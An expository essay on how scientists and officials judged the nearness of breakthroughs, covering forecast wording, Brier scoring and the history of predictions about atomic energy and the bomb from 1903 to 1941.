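# How contemporaries judge how near a technological breakthrough is, and how reliable their judgements are

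## What it means to judge that a breakthrough is near

Scientists, officials and journalists often say how far off they think a breakthrough is. Such a statement is a proximity judgement. A breakthrough here is a decisive technical achievement that lets people do something nobody could do in practice before, such as fly in a powered aircraft or keep a nuclear reaction going. In a talk in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed hopes of power from the transmutation of atoms as "the merest moonshine", according to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*. On 2 December 1942 a team under Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago.

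The two dates together make Rutherford look foolish, and he may have been wrong, but judging that requires knowing what he was ruling out, by what means and over what period. Drawing a lesson about experts in general also requires knowing how many other dismissals from the 1930s have proved correct.

### The forms a judgement takes

The most absolute judgement is that a breakthrough is impossible. A single success at any later date refutes this, but no length of waiting confirms it. Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), distinguished two ways of getting it wrong. In a failure of nerve, the critic has the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. The basics of aeronautics were already in print when the astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to prove that flight was impossible. In a failure of imagination, the critic reasons correctly from everything known but does not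 allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke's example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn the chemistry of the stars. Within decades, he was refuted by the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from the light they give off. Clarke faulted Comte only for treating the limits of known methods as permanent, not for failing to imagine a spectroscope.

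"Remote" is much harder to check, because people attach different numbers to it. *Words of Estimative Probability*, by the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent, describes a similar problem with a 1951 official estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A reader at the State Department asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but the colleagues who had approved the sentence had meant anything from 20% to 80%. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a later survey by another analyst, David Wark, found general agreement about "probable" and its near equivalents and much disagreement about other expressions. Ordinary readers differ too. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Adam Kucharski collected over 150,000 judgements from more than 5,000 people who chose to take an online quiz, and "realistic possibility"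 produced the widest spread of any phrase tested.

A breakthrough called "remote" may be unlikely or far off in time, and someone could believe either without the other. According to *Statement of the Problem*, a chapter of the US government's 1945 history of the bomb project (the Smyth Report), atomic power still seemed far off even after the discovery of fission, and many scientists also felt that it might never come. Even when "remote" means unlikely, people attach different probabilities to it. The British government's fixed scale, *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), uses "remote chance" for anything up to about 5%, but Fermi, asked in 1939 what "remote possibility" meant, said ten per cent, as the physicist Leo Szilard remembered it in *The Intellectual Migration*.

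Even a forecast that gives a date can be ambiguous, because "fifty years" may be a best guess, an earliest date or a latest date. If the breakthrough comes after twenty years, the forecast was right if it meant "within fifty years" but wrong if it meant "at least fifty". A date alone also doesn't show how sure the speaker was.

A forecast that gives the probability of a breakthrough by a certain date, such as "10% by 1950", removes both ambiguities. But a single outcome cannot refute it unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%, so people can only check such forecasts in batches.

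The last form is the conditional judgement, such as that a breakthrough will not come "with present means", or that it is ten years away "if the money is spent". If the condition is never met, the judgement cannot be scored as right or wrong. Conditions also get dropped when judgements are reported. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) argues that Rutherford was speaking only about reactions set off by beams of protons, and that he was right about those. The *Evening Star*'s *Marsh of Science* (1933), a cabled story in a New Zealand newspaper, reported his remark without that limit.

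All these forms need a resolution criterion, a stated condition that decides whether the forecast came true. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the forecasting company FutureSearch, uses the question "Will Waymo expand to London?" (Waymo runs driverless taxis). Nobody can answer this until someone defines "expand", which could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these events are months apart. In 1940 American physicists estimated that it would take about a year and $100,000 to show whether a chain reaction in uranium and graphite would work. The reactor ran about two and a half years later. Whether their estimate was wrong depends on whether "show" requires a working reactor or only a convincing measurement, and on when the work received its funding.

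The same trouble is worse for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Some researchers object that AGI is not a coherent threshold, because abilities arrive unevenly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) partly agrees, noting that a system ahead of people in 80% of domains might be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. It recommends stating exactly what is being predicted and tracking several capabilities instead of a single line of progress. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) proposes grading each definition of AGI as low, partial or high on five criteria, with written reasons, and separately examining who has the authority to change it. That authority matters because revising a definition after the event can change which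 forecasts count as correct.

### Fission and the chain reaction

The atomic cases involve nuclear fission. An atom's nucleus contains protons and neutrons. In fission, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, such as uranium, which releases energy and, on average, two or three new neutrons. If those neutrons split further nuclei, the result is a chain reaction. In the simplest picture, each fission causes two more, and a physicist recorded by Web of Stories calculates that this gives a thousand neutrons after ten steps and a million after twenty.

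In a real lump of uranium, many neutrons cause no fission because they escape through the surface or are absorbed by impurities or by uranium atoms that don't split. Whether a chain reaction can sustain itself depends on how many neutrons from each fission, on average, go on to cause another. If that number is 0.9, 1,000 neutrons fall to about five after fifty steps, while at 1.1 they grow to over 100,000. An onlooker would therefore notice nothing from an arrangement slightly below one, even when a small improvement would make the reaction sustain itself.

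Natural uranium makes this hard. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the form that slow neutrons split easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons of intermediate speed without splitting. Physicists saw that they could mix the uranium with a moderator, a light material such as graphite that slows neutrons past those intermediate speeds, as in the Chicago reactor. Or they could separate out the uranium-235, which is laborious because the two forms are chemically identical. A larger mass helps in either case, because it has less surface for neutrons to escape through relative to the volume in which they cause fission. The critical size is the size at which fission produces just enough neutrons to replace those lost.

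A bomb requires fast neutrons and either nearly pure uranium-235 or plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Chemists can extract plutonium because it is chemically different from uranium.

### Possibility, discovery and engineering

"How far off is atomic energy?" combines three questions: whether it is physically possible, whether someone will make the missing discovery, and how long the building will take once people know the principle.

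Whether a technology is possible in principle and how soon it can be built are separate questions, and different evidence bears on each. Charles Babbage understood the principles of automatic computing in the nineteenth century, but Clarke says his machine was never finished because nobody could yet cut cogs and gears precisely enough. A biographer concluded that the engine would doubtless remain a theoretical possibility for ever. The principles were sound, but it took about a hundred years for them to be put into practice.

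Discovery was the part of the atomic bomb's development that was hard to plan. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) charts the steps the project required and grades each by difficulty. Physicists had been splitting uranium in the laboratory since 1934 without realising it, until the German chemist Otto Hahn recognised fission in December 1938. By Ord's account, only two people, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before the news of fission, and three more reached the idea independently within about a week after it. Szilard had the chain reaction in mind five years before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain it, so Clarke went too far in holding that breakthroughs of this sort can never be anticipated. But Szilard could not have said when such a nucleus would be found.

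Engineering is easier to estimate, but the quantities needed in 1940 were daunting. The United States had produced no more than a few grams of uranium metal, and a graphite reactor would need tons, with many impurities limited to a few parts per million. Ord also lists political commitment as a separate requirement. American spending in the last three years of the project was more than a hundred times that of the first three, so anyone forecasting the engineering also had to forecast a government decision.

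Some invented numbers show why it pays to keep the questions apart. Suppose a physicist in 1935 thinks it 80% likely that nature permits a self-sustaining reaction. If it does, the physicist gives a 20% chance that someone finds it within ten years, and then a 50% chance that engineers build a reactor before the ten years are up. The forecast for a reactor by 1945 is

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8%.

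Suppose someone now makes the discovery, and it proves the reaction possible. Only the last factor remains, so the forecast jumps to around 50% (more if the news comes early in the decade, less if late). The forecast has changed from "remote" to "quite possibly soon" in an afternoon, although nobody has made a mistake. The actual news came in stages. A history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, describes how experiments in New York and Paris showed in March 1939 that fission releases neutrons. According to the Smyth Report, physicists still could not say in the summer of 1940 whether a chain reaction could be achieved.

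A forecast of "atomic energy by 1942" would be true if it meant a self-sustaining chain reaction, but false if it meant a power station. The Chicago reactor achieved such a reaction that year, but it had no cooling system and supplied no useful power. The Smyth Report compares the gap between a chain reaction and a large power source or an explosive to the gap between the discovery of fire and the steam locomotive.

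### Scoring forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match how often things happen: of all the events given 10%, about one in ten should occur. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a single forecast it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 10% for something that then happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, which is dreadful; the worst possible score is 1, for calling something impossible and seeing it happen.

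If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 10% chance and one of them occurs, the squared errors total 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90, an average of 0.09. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who heard only about the event that occurred would think otherwise. Such misses should be expected, because at least one of ten independent events with a 10% chance each happens about 65% of the time.

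One missed forecast is weak evidence about a forecaster's judgement. If one physicist gives a breakthrough a 10% chance and another gives it 50%, and it happens, the outcome favours the second forecast by five to one. That is a reason to trust the second physicist somewhat more, but it is far from enough to settle how good either physicist's judgement is.

Besides being calibrated, a skilled forecaster gives higher probabilities to the events that occur than to those that don't. In the example, someone who gave 80% to the event that occurred and 5% to each of the others would have an average score of about 0.006, far better than the calibrated forecaster's 0.09. Someone who said "impossible" all ten times would average 0.10, hardly worse than the calibrated forecaster. Ten forecasts are therefore too few to distinguish a forecaster with well-judged doubts from one who calls everything impossible,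 and few scientists have left even ten clear judgements about breakthroughs.

### Who is judging, and which judgements survive

An insider works on the problem and has access to its unpublished results. Anyone without that access is an outsider, however eminent. When the Paris group published its neutron results in 1939, Szilard argued that the Americans could force the French physicist Frédéric Joliot to stop publishing too by keeping their own results secret, because "we would know his results and he would not know our results". Even insiders could lack access to work in other countries. Ord notes that the American programme overlooked the fast-neutron uranium-235 bomb for two years, until British scientists explained it. Insiders may also want funds or have spent years on the work, so better information need not produce a better forecast.

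A base rate is how often something happens in a set of comparable cases. If engineers promise a machine within ten years, the relevant base rate is the share of earlier ten-year promises that were kept. This is easy to calculate once someone has chosen the set, but people can disagree about which set to use. For example, a reactor planned during a war could count as a wartime weapons project, most of which deliver something, or as an attempt to develop a wholly new source of energy.

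Base rates are hard to get from anecdotes because people remember the striking cases. Suppose 1,000 scientists each called some invention impossible, and 20 were wrong. Readers of a book about those 20 would believe that such verdicts nearly always fail, when the true rate is 2%. According to Clarke's first law, a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong". The SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* suggests that "guidelines" would be more accurate than "laws", and a book of famous failures cannot support anything stronger, because nobody has counted the denials that proved right. The use of Rutherford in arguments about AI draws the same complaint.

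Letters, lectures and committee papers are the best evidence of what people meant and what they knew when they made a judgement. Together with case histories, they can show how a judgement went wrong, but not how often judgements go wrong. Measuring that requires large collections of old forecasts scored afterwards, and their main weakness is vague wording, which leaves the scorer to decide which forecasts were correct. Surveys record the spread of expert opinion and how it changes over time, long before anyone can say who was right. Forecasting contests test calibration on questions with fixed criteria, but mostly over months or a few years. Physical and statistical measurements can show how far a technology is from a breakthrough, if someone knows the threshold. Probability models use past frequencies to estimate the chance of a breakthrough per year, and the results depend heavily on which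 past cases the modeller includes.

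## Documents: what physicists said about atomic energy, 1903 to 1940

Scientists argued in public about atomic energy for almost forty years before the Chicago reactor ran. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects what they said in lectures, letters, newspapers and laboratory notebooks, from the first years of radioactivity to the end of 1939. It covers people who chose to speak on the subject, so it shows the range of opinion better than it shows what the average physicist thought.

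### The range of opinion before fission

In 1903 Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked with Rutherford in Montreal, called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might only need a detonator. There was already good evidence that the energy existed, since radium stayed slightly warmer than its surroundings without burning anything. Later, precise measurements of atomic masses let physicists calculate how much energy a nuclear reaction would release. Francis Aston, who made those measurements, said in 1922 that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. But nobody knew how to get the energy out. Badash and colleagues record these judgements, among many others:

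| Year | Who | How far off? |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | Soddy | The knowledge of how to release the energy is lacking, but only for now |
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky, Russian mineralogist | Inevitable, either in the near future or after a century |
| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane, British biochemist | It will come, but after travel to the moon |
| 1928–30 | Robert Millikan, head of Caltech | Nature holds no large store that people could set off |
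| 1934 | Albert Einstein, in a newspaper headline | The effort is "fruitless" |
| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie, French physicist | Researchers will learn to make explosive nuclear chain reactions |
| 1935 | Arthur Eddington, British astrophysicist | No more than "a dream for idle moments" |
| 1936 | Niels Bohr, Danish physicist | Getting remoter as knowledge advances |
| January 1939 | H. C. Dickinson, US National Bureau of Standards | "Possible, but unattainable practically" |

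Most of these judgements are hard to score. Vernadsky's would have been right for almost any date at which atomic energy arrived. Haldane's is the easiest to check because it puts two events in order. It was wrong, since the first reactor came more than 26 years before the moon landing. Dickinson's appeared in the same month that news of fission reached the United States.

The optimists could not name a mechanism for releasing atomic energy. At the Nobel ceremonies, Joliot-Curie argued from the pace of progress that people who could now build up and break down elements at will would presumably learn to do it explosively. He was right, but the same argument would have supported many predictions that proved wrong.

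Some pessimists had more detailed arguments. Millikan pointed out that, according to Aston's data, only the heaviest elements release energy when they break apart, and that these make up less than one per cent of all matter. He also trusted that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork". Badash and colleagues object that one per cent of the earth's crust is still an enormous amount of material, and that Millikan ignored the energy that light elements release when they fuse, which Eddington and Aston had already described publicly. In Clarke's terms this was a failure of nerve, because Millikan had the relevant facts.

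Bohr's case is more troubling, because he was reading a real trend in which each advance in understanding the nucleus had made practical atomic energy look more distant. By 1936 he thought that a particle hitting a nucleus violently enough might knock out several particles, or even make the whole nucleus explode. But such an impact was far beyond any existing machine, and he did not think it would yield controlled energy for practical use. Within three years, physicists found that a slow neutron, which brings very little energy of motion to the collision, could split a uranium nucleus.

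### Rutherford's moonshine

Rutherford had doubted atomic power long before 1933. In a letter of January 1922 he told a friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, not to worry about atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". The New York Times' *Pictures Electrons Speeding in Atom* (1923) carried the subheading "He doubts atomic power".

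Two discoveries at Rutherford's own laboratory in Cambridge then raised public hopes. In 1932 James Chadwick identified the neutron, and John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei with protons from an accelerator. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* quotes a British newspaper that cited Rutherford as its authority and said the electrical power available to mankind might be "multiplied 160 times".

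He objected that the process was inefficient. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electron volts (MeV, the usual unit of energy in nuclear physics), far more than the proton had brought in. But Badash and colleagues report from a later lecture that only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. If each proton carries 1 MeV, the machine uses 100 million MeV for every 17 MeV released, a ratio of about six million to one.

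Reports differ on how much Rutherford ruled out in September 1933. Badash and colleagues quote him as dismissing only the use of atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The London *Times*, as quoted by Backreaction, reported that he called the proton process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and extended that verdict to anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms. *Atomic Transmutation* left out any conditions, but also called it certain that the neutron would prove "a very powerful weapon of research". A cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) was headed "A theory exploded". A. S. Eve's 1939 biography of Rutherford gives the most sweeping version, that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially valuable extent.

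None of these versions is a transcript, and Rutherford's biographer John Campbell warns on his website, *Quotes By and About Rutherford*, that the quotations change with time and country. If the first wording is accurate, Rutherford was right, but if Eve's is, he was proved wrong within about twenty years, when a reactor first generated electricity in 1951. *Europhysics News* (2011) takes the middle position that the remark was true of a single reaction and that it took a chain reaction to change the situation.

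Other scientists disagreed about it at once. An Associated Press story in the *New York Herald Tribune* quoted several American scientists, and three of them, including the Columbia physicist I. I. Rabi, accepted Rutherford's technical point. H. H. Sheldon of New York University would not believe that the discovery of new principles had ended. Ernest Lawrence, who was building ever larger accelerators at Berkeley, was unsure of eventual success but called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". On the figures above, his accuracy had to improve about six-million-fold to break even. Sheldon's objection was better, though he couldn't have said which principle was missing.

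The historian John Jenkin doubts that Rutherford meant what he said. In a 2011 article quoted by Backreaction, he argues that the later dismissals were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible weapon. If so, they were not honest forecasts, and we can learn little from them about Rutherford's judgement. One story, first printed in 1961, fits this reading. At a Royal Society social event around 1930, Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on nuclear transformation might someday matter to the country's defence. Hankey took this for a genuine intuition, but Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether it was more than idle talk.

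In a public lecture in January 1936, printed in *Nature*, Rutherford again dismissed accelerators as a source of power, but said that neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way of "producing slow neutrons in quantity with little expenditure of energy". A fission chain reaction does almost exactly this, because it makes its own neutrons and a moderator slows them down. The lecture is evidence against the theory of a deliberate disguise, since a man trying to hide the route to atomic energy would hardly have described it to an audience. The simpler reading is that he thought the known methods hopeless and knew roughly what kind of discovery would change his mind.

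### Szilard's idea and his patent

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech. By his own later account, he was crossing a street that autumn when he realised that an element which gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He also took Rutherford a scheme that used charged particles instead of neutrons. Alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Rutherford knew how rarely such collisions succeed and was exasperated. Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that he "was thrown out of Rutherford's office". Badash and colleagues suggest that this rebuff may have turned him towards neutrons, which is hard to reconcile with his account of the street crossing.

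Szilard's patent is firmer evidence, and the historian Alex Wellerstein discusses it on his blog, Restricted Data. Szilard filed it in June 1934 and completed it in April 1935, and the Patent Office kept it secret at his request. Its central idea was sound. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them, and they could carry a reaction from one nucleus to the next. Szilard also sketched a way to draw off the heat and use it to run a turbine.

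The patent did not identify a suitable nucleus. Szilard's worked example alternated between carbon and beryllium, and it relied on pairs of neutrons bound together, which nobody had observed. Each step produced one particle for each one it used up, so the reaction could not grow. A full cycle would have released about 3.3 MeV, compared with about 200 MeV for one fission. He also considered a reaction in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and emits two, which could grow, but by Wellerstein's calculation it consumes 1.67 MeV each time. Szilard came closer in an application from March 1934, which described chains of ordinary neutrons and mentioned uranium and thorium. But he chose these elements because they are radioactive, which by itself does not make an element suitable, and he did not expect them to split.

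Wellerstein concludes that it was reasonable to dismiss all this in 1934. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he told Katja Grace that the other physicists were neither foolish nor unimaginative. The patent presumed a nuclear process that nobody had seen, and no experiment supported it. Only someone who already knows about fission can tell which parts of the patent were right.

A reader named Gene, who has studied the patent's history, objects in the comments on Restricted Data. He says that the doubters had not read the patent, so its errors cannot explain their doubts, and that most of them believed atomic energy was impossible. He also defends the choice of beryllium, because the atomic masses published at the time were wrong and implied that the reaction would release energy. Wellerstein replies that Gene is picking out "elements of rightness from the swamp of wrongness" and judging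 Szilard more kindly than his contemporaries.

Gene's point about the masses shows that Szilard reasoned sensibly from the data he had, but Wellerstein seems right that others had little reason to expect him to succeed. Still, Szilard recalled wanting about £2,000 to test the elements one by one, which seems cheap for even a small chance of atomic power, and he couldn't raise it. It is unclear whether the search would have worked. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard was not an especially clever experimenter and planned to start a long way from uranium, and that Fermi had already bombarded uranium without recognising fission. Gene thinks Szilard would have noticed fission because, unlike Fermi, he was looking for emitted neutrons.

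Even Szilard eventually lost hope. His last promising candidate, indium, failed, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, asking to withdraw it. That same month in Berlin, Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium where they had expected radium, the first chemical evidence of fission. On 26 January 1939 Szilard cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

### The first months of 1939

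Otto Frisch, one of the two physicists who had worked out what Hahn's result meant, explained it to Bohr on 3 January. Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" He then sailed for the United States, and the news had reached Princeton by 16 January.

On the night of 25 January, John Dunning and two colleagues at Columbia University detected the large bursts of energy from splitting uranium. "Here is real atomic energy!" Dunning wrote in his laboratory notebook. The next day he noted that everything now depended on whether fission released more neutrons, which might keep the reaction going. On 27 January he recorded an agreement to keep the matter quiet because of its international implications, but Bohr and Fermi had already announced fission at a conference in Washington the day before. According to Badash and colleagues, a reporter at the conference put the story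 on the front page of the Washington *Evening Star* on 28 January, adding that as a practical source of power the finding had "at present no significance".

Luis Alvarez, at Berkeley, learned of fission from a newspaper. When he told Robert Oppenheimer, Oppenheimer "proved" that it was impossible, arguing from the energy barrier that holds a nucleus together. Some hours later Alvarez showed him the pulses from fission on an oscilloscope. Within minutes Oppenheimer suggested that neutrons should come off too, and he was soon talking about power and bombs. Alvarez gave this account decades later, so the timings are uncertain. But a letter of 5 February confirms Oppenheimer's interest in bombs. In it he speculated that a ten-centimetre cube of a uranium compound "might very well blow itself to hell".

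Some physicists who accepted fission did not think of a chain reaction, or did not believe one was possible. Frisch recalled that when a colleague in Copenhagen suggested the idea, he rejected it because uranium deposits would have blown up long ago if uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Rutherford had used nearly the same argument in 1922. The argument applies only to uranium as miners find it, not to purified uranium arranged among blocks of graphite.

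#### Fermi's ten per cent

Around 1 February Szilard proposed that physicists stop publishing on the subject, in case German scientists were reading. Fermi answered "Nuts!" As Szilard told it, Fermi explained that there was only a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi, who was in the room, asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Badash and colleagues take the proposal and Fermi's "Nuts!" from Szilard's reminiscences, which appeared in 1968, after his death. The rest of the exchange comes from the same reminiscences, as reprinted in *The Intellectual Migration*.

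The figure therefore depends on the memory of one man, who was arguing the other side. If it is accurate, Fermi gave it before anyone had measured the neutrons, and too few of them would have made a chain reaction impossible. He changed his mind quickly. After the March experiments in Paris and New York detected the neutrons, Szilard and Teller persuaded him to delay publishing his paper.

Fermi and Szilard may not have disagreed much about the physics. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, describes Szilard as believing that a bomb could be built and Fermi as sceptical. But she also quotes Szilard saying that the two rarely disagreed on scientific matters and disagreed from the start about "principles of action in the face of the approaching war". Two people can both put the chance of something at ten per cent and still disagree about whether it calls for urgent action.

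Some retellings add that about a year later Fermi said useful power from fission was fifty years away. Badash and colleagues do not mention this remark, but they also omit the ten per cent estimate, and their study stops at the end of 1939. Unlike the ten per cent estimate, the fifty-year remark has no named witness. It should not count as evidence of what Fermi thought until someone traces it to a letter, a lecture or a person who heard it.

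#### Bohr's objection and the British doubts

By spring the argument had moved from whether a chain reaction was possible to whether anyone could build a bomb. In February Bohr had worked out that slow neutrons were splitting only the rare uranium-235. This made a bomb easier to imagine, but building one would be harder because uranium-235 would have to be separated from the rest of the uranium. At a discussion in Princeton, Bohr said that it "would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb", and he took that to mean it could not be done. The wording comes from the physicist John Wheeler, who was there and dated the discussion to 16 March in one account and 16 April in another. In Teller's later account, Bohr said that the whole country would have to become a factory.

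Bohr thought a bomb was physically possible. At a meeting of the American Physical Society at the end of April, he insisted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could, in theory, destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. He was also roughly right about the effort a bomb would take, which eventually cost the United States two billion dollars, but he wrongly assumed that no country would make that effort.

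The French group's second paper, published on 22 April, put the number of neutrons at 3.5 per fission, above the true figure of about 2.5. The paper alarmed people in several countries. In Britain George Thomson and Lawrence Bragg, two leading physicists, alerted the government. According to Badash and colleagues, the British view was that a power source had an even chance and an explosive was far less likely, but that even a slim possibility needed investigating. Within four days a minister was asking colleagues to secure Belgian uranium. In Germany officials at a conference on 29 April decided to obtain all the uranium in the country.

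British interest soon faded. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, felt that a bomb could not be made. Frederick Lindemann of Oxford, who usually disagreed with Tizard, got Winston Churchill to send the air minister the same advice in August. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist at Birmingham, worried about publishing a calculation of critical size that June. He went ahead once he was convinced that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely and that nobody would separate enough uranium-235. The following spring he and Frisch calculated that a bomb needed only a few kilograms of uranium-235, not tons.

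Physicists' actions in the summer of 1939 are also evidence of how near they thought the breakthrough was. Fermi left New York to study cosmic rays in Michigan. Szilard, who had borrowed money from friends to rent radium for experiments, stayed and wrote to suppliers about pure graphite. He also drafted the letter that Einstein signed on 2 August to warn President Roosevelt. Even Szilard thought a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to go by boat.

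### What the forecasters missed

Before 1939 almost everyone reasoned from known processes. Optimists hoped to improve them, while pessimists calculated that no improvement would be enough. Badash and colleagues conclude that nobody anticipated a new phenomenon such as fission. In the comments on Restricted Data, Wellerstein makes an exception for the German chemist Ida Noddack. She suggested in 1934 that Fermi's uranium might be breaking into large pieces, but few people pursued the idea.

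They had good reason to overlook this. In four decades of experiments, nuclei had given off only small particles: electrons, protons, neutrons and alpha particles. In a BBC lecture a month after the moonshine speech, Rutherford had also argued that nuclei are so far apart that the break-up of one would probably not affect its neighbours. His argument fitted everything observed until then, but it failed because fission releases neutrons, which can cross the gaps.

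The pessimists' calculations were mostly correct, and no accelerator of the kind Rutherford discussed ever became a power station. Some of them went wrong by concluding from "no known process will do this" that "this will not happen". The careful ones avoided this mistake by attaching conditions, as Rutherford did in his 1936 lecture. A reader of that lecture would have known what to watch for, but not whether it would take three years or a hundred.

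Physicists accepted fission within days of its discovery, and by the end of April most of those working on it took a chain reaction seriously. But many of the best-informed people in Britain and America were still doubtful about a bomb when war broke out in September. Fission had been discovered, so they were now judging an engineering problem, but they had a poor estimate of how much uranium-235 a bomb required and no idea what a government at war would spend.

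### Documents and memories

Badash and colleagues regard documents from 1939 as better evidence than reminiscences, and their own material supports this. Philip Morrison and Robert Wilson were graduate students together at Berkeley when news of fission arrived. Decades later Morrison summed up his reaction as "Bombs", while Wilson remembered thinking of a machine for producing energy. Both memories may be accurate, but by then both men knew about Hiroshima, which could have influenced what they remembered. In 1983 Badash and colleagues also sent questionnaires to 70 scientists who had been active in 1939, and 37 replied. Most of the 70 were chosen because they had published on fission, so the replies cannot represent physicists who heard the news and thought little of it.

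Documents can also mislead. A scientist talking to a reporter may play down a possibility to calm people, as Fermi seems to have done that spring. A notebook establishes what its owner wrote on a given night, but not what he had thought years earlier. Dunning wrote in January 1939 that he had considered a self-sustaining neutron reaction "since 1932-35". If he had, Ord's count of two people who had the idea before fission was discovered is too low, but the only evidence is Dunning's own statement, written after the discovery.

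The evidence for Lev Landau, the other person in Ord's count, is no better. Landau supposedly said in 1934 that if somebody found a neutron reaction that released more neutrons, "one is all set". The remark comes from Peierls, who repeated it at a symposium on the history of nuclear physics in the 1970s. Szilard's claim is much stronger because his patent applications date from 1934, though he may have embellished his story about the street crossing over the years.

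## Official estimates: how soon there would be a bomb, 1940 to 1952

From 1940 the best-informed judgements about atomic energy appeared in secret government papers. Scientific advisers had to give ministers and generals dates and costs for a bomb, which makes their estimates easier to check than most of what physicists had said in public before the war.

### From tons to pounds

The cost of a bomb depended mainly on how much uranium-235 it needed and how much each kilogram cost to separate. Nobody knew either number, and Ord points out that the two uncertainties multiply. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie in Paris, published an estimate of the critical mass that would have made a bomb too heavy for any aircraft to carry: 44 tons, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer that reflected escaping neutrons back into the uranium.

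Ten months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated "about one pound". They were the first to consider fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235. In a secret paper for the British government, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they admitted that they had too little experience of large chemical plants to estimate the cost reliably, but still called it "certainly not prohibitive".

Both figures were far off. The Hiroshima bomb contained 50 to 60 kg of uranium-235, which is over a hundred times Frisch and Peierls's pound and less than a two-hundredth of Perrin's lower figure. The bomb held more than the minimum needed, so the pound was less wrong than this comparison suggests. But Frisch and Peierls's figure correctly implied that a rich country could build a bomb.

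The British government set up a committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, to examine the idea. In July 1941 the committee reported that 10 kg would make a bomb equal to about 3,600 tons of TNT. It expected Britain to have enough uranium-235 for one bomb by late 1943, barring a major and entirely unforeseen difficulty. The Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* rounds this to about two years. The committee expected the separation plant to cost £5 million, then worth $20 million.

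The committee estimated the bomb's explosive power well but its cost very badly. The Hiroshima bomb was about four times as powerful as the one the committee proposed and used five or six times as much uranium. Ord finds that the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times the committee's estimate. He describes the British plant as making ten bombs a year, but the committee specified a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month. By the end of the war the American plants were also producing close to a kilogram a day, so the factor of 40 compares plants with similar output. Running the American plants cost about 70 times the British estimate per bomb, or around 13 times per kilogram.

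The committee's date is harder to judge because Britain never built the plant. It was more than a year and a half before the Americans had enough material for a uranium bomb. But the committee assumed a prompt start, and the United States made its major commitment only in September 1942. Counting the same 29 months from then gives February 1945, which is still about six months too early.

The MAUD report mattered most in America. Alex Wellerstein told Grace that by 1941 the Americans thought reactors were probably feasible but bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort. The head of the American uranium committee filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and won over several influential Americans. Nobody can say whether they would have been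 as keen if the British cost estimate had been accurate.

### The American forecasts

In May 1941 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported on uranium. Its chairman, the Chicago physicist Arthur Compton, wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that atomic power for ships could hardly come less than three years after the first chain reaction. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes this as a forecast of ship power "in three or four years", which turns a minimum wait after the chain reaction into a forecast counted from 1941. The first nuclear submarine sailed in January 1955, twelve years after the first chain reaction in Chicago, so Compton's statement was correct but the shortened version would have been badly wrong.

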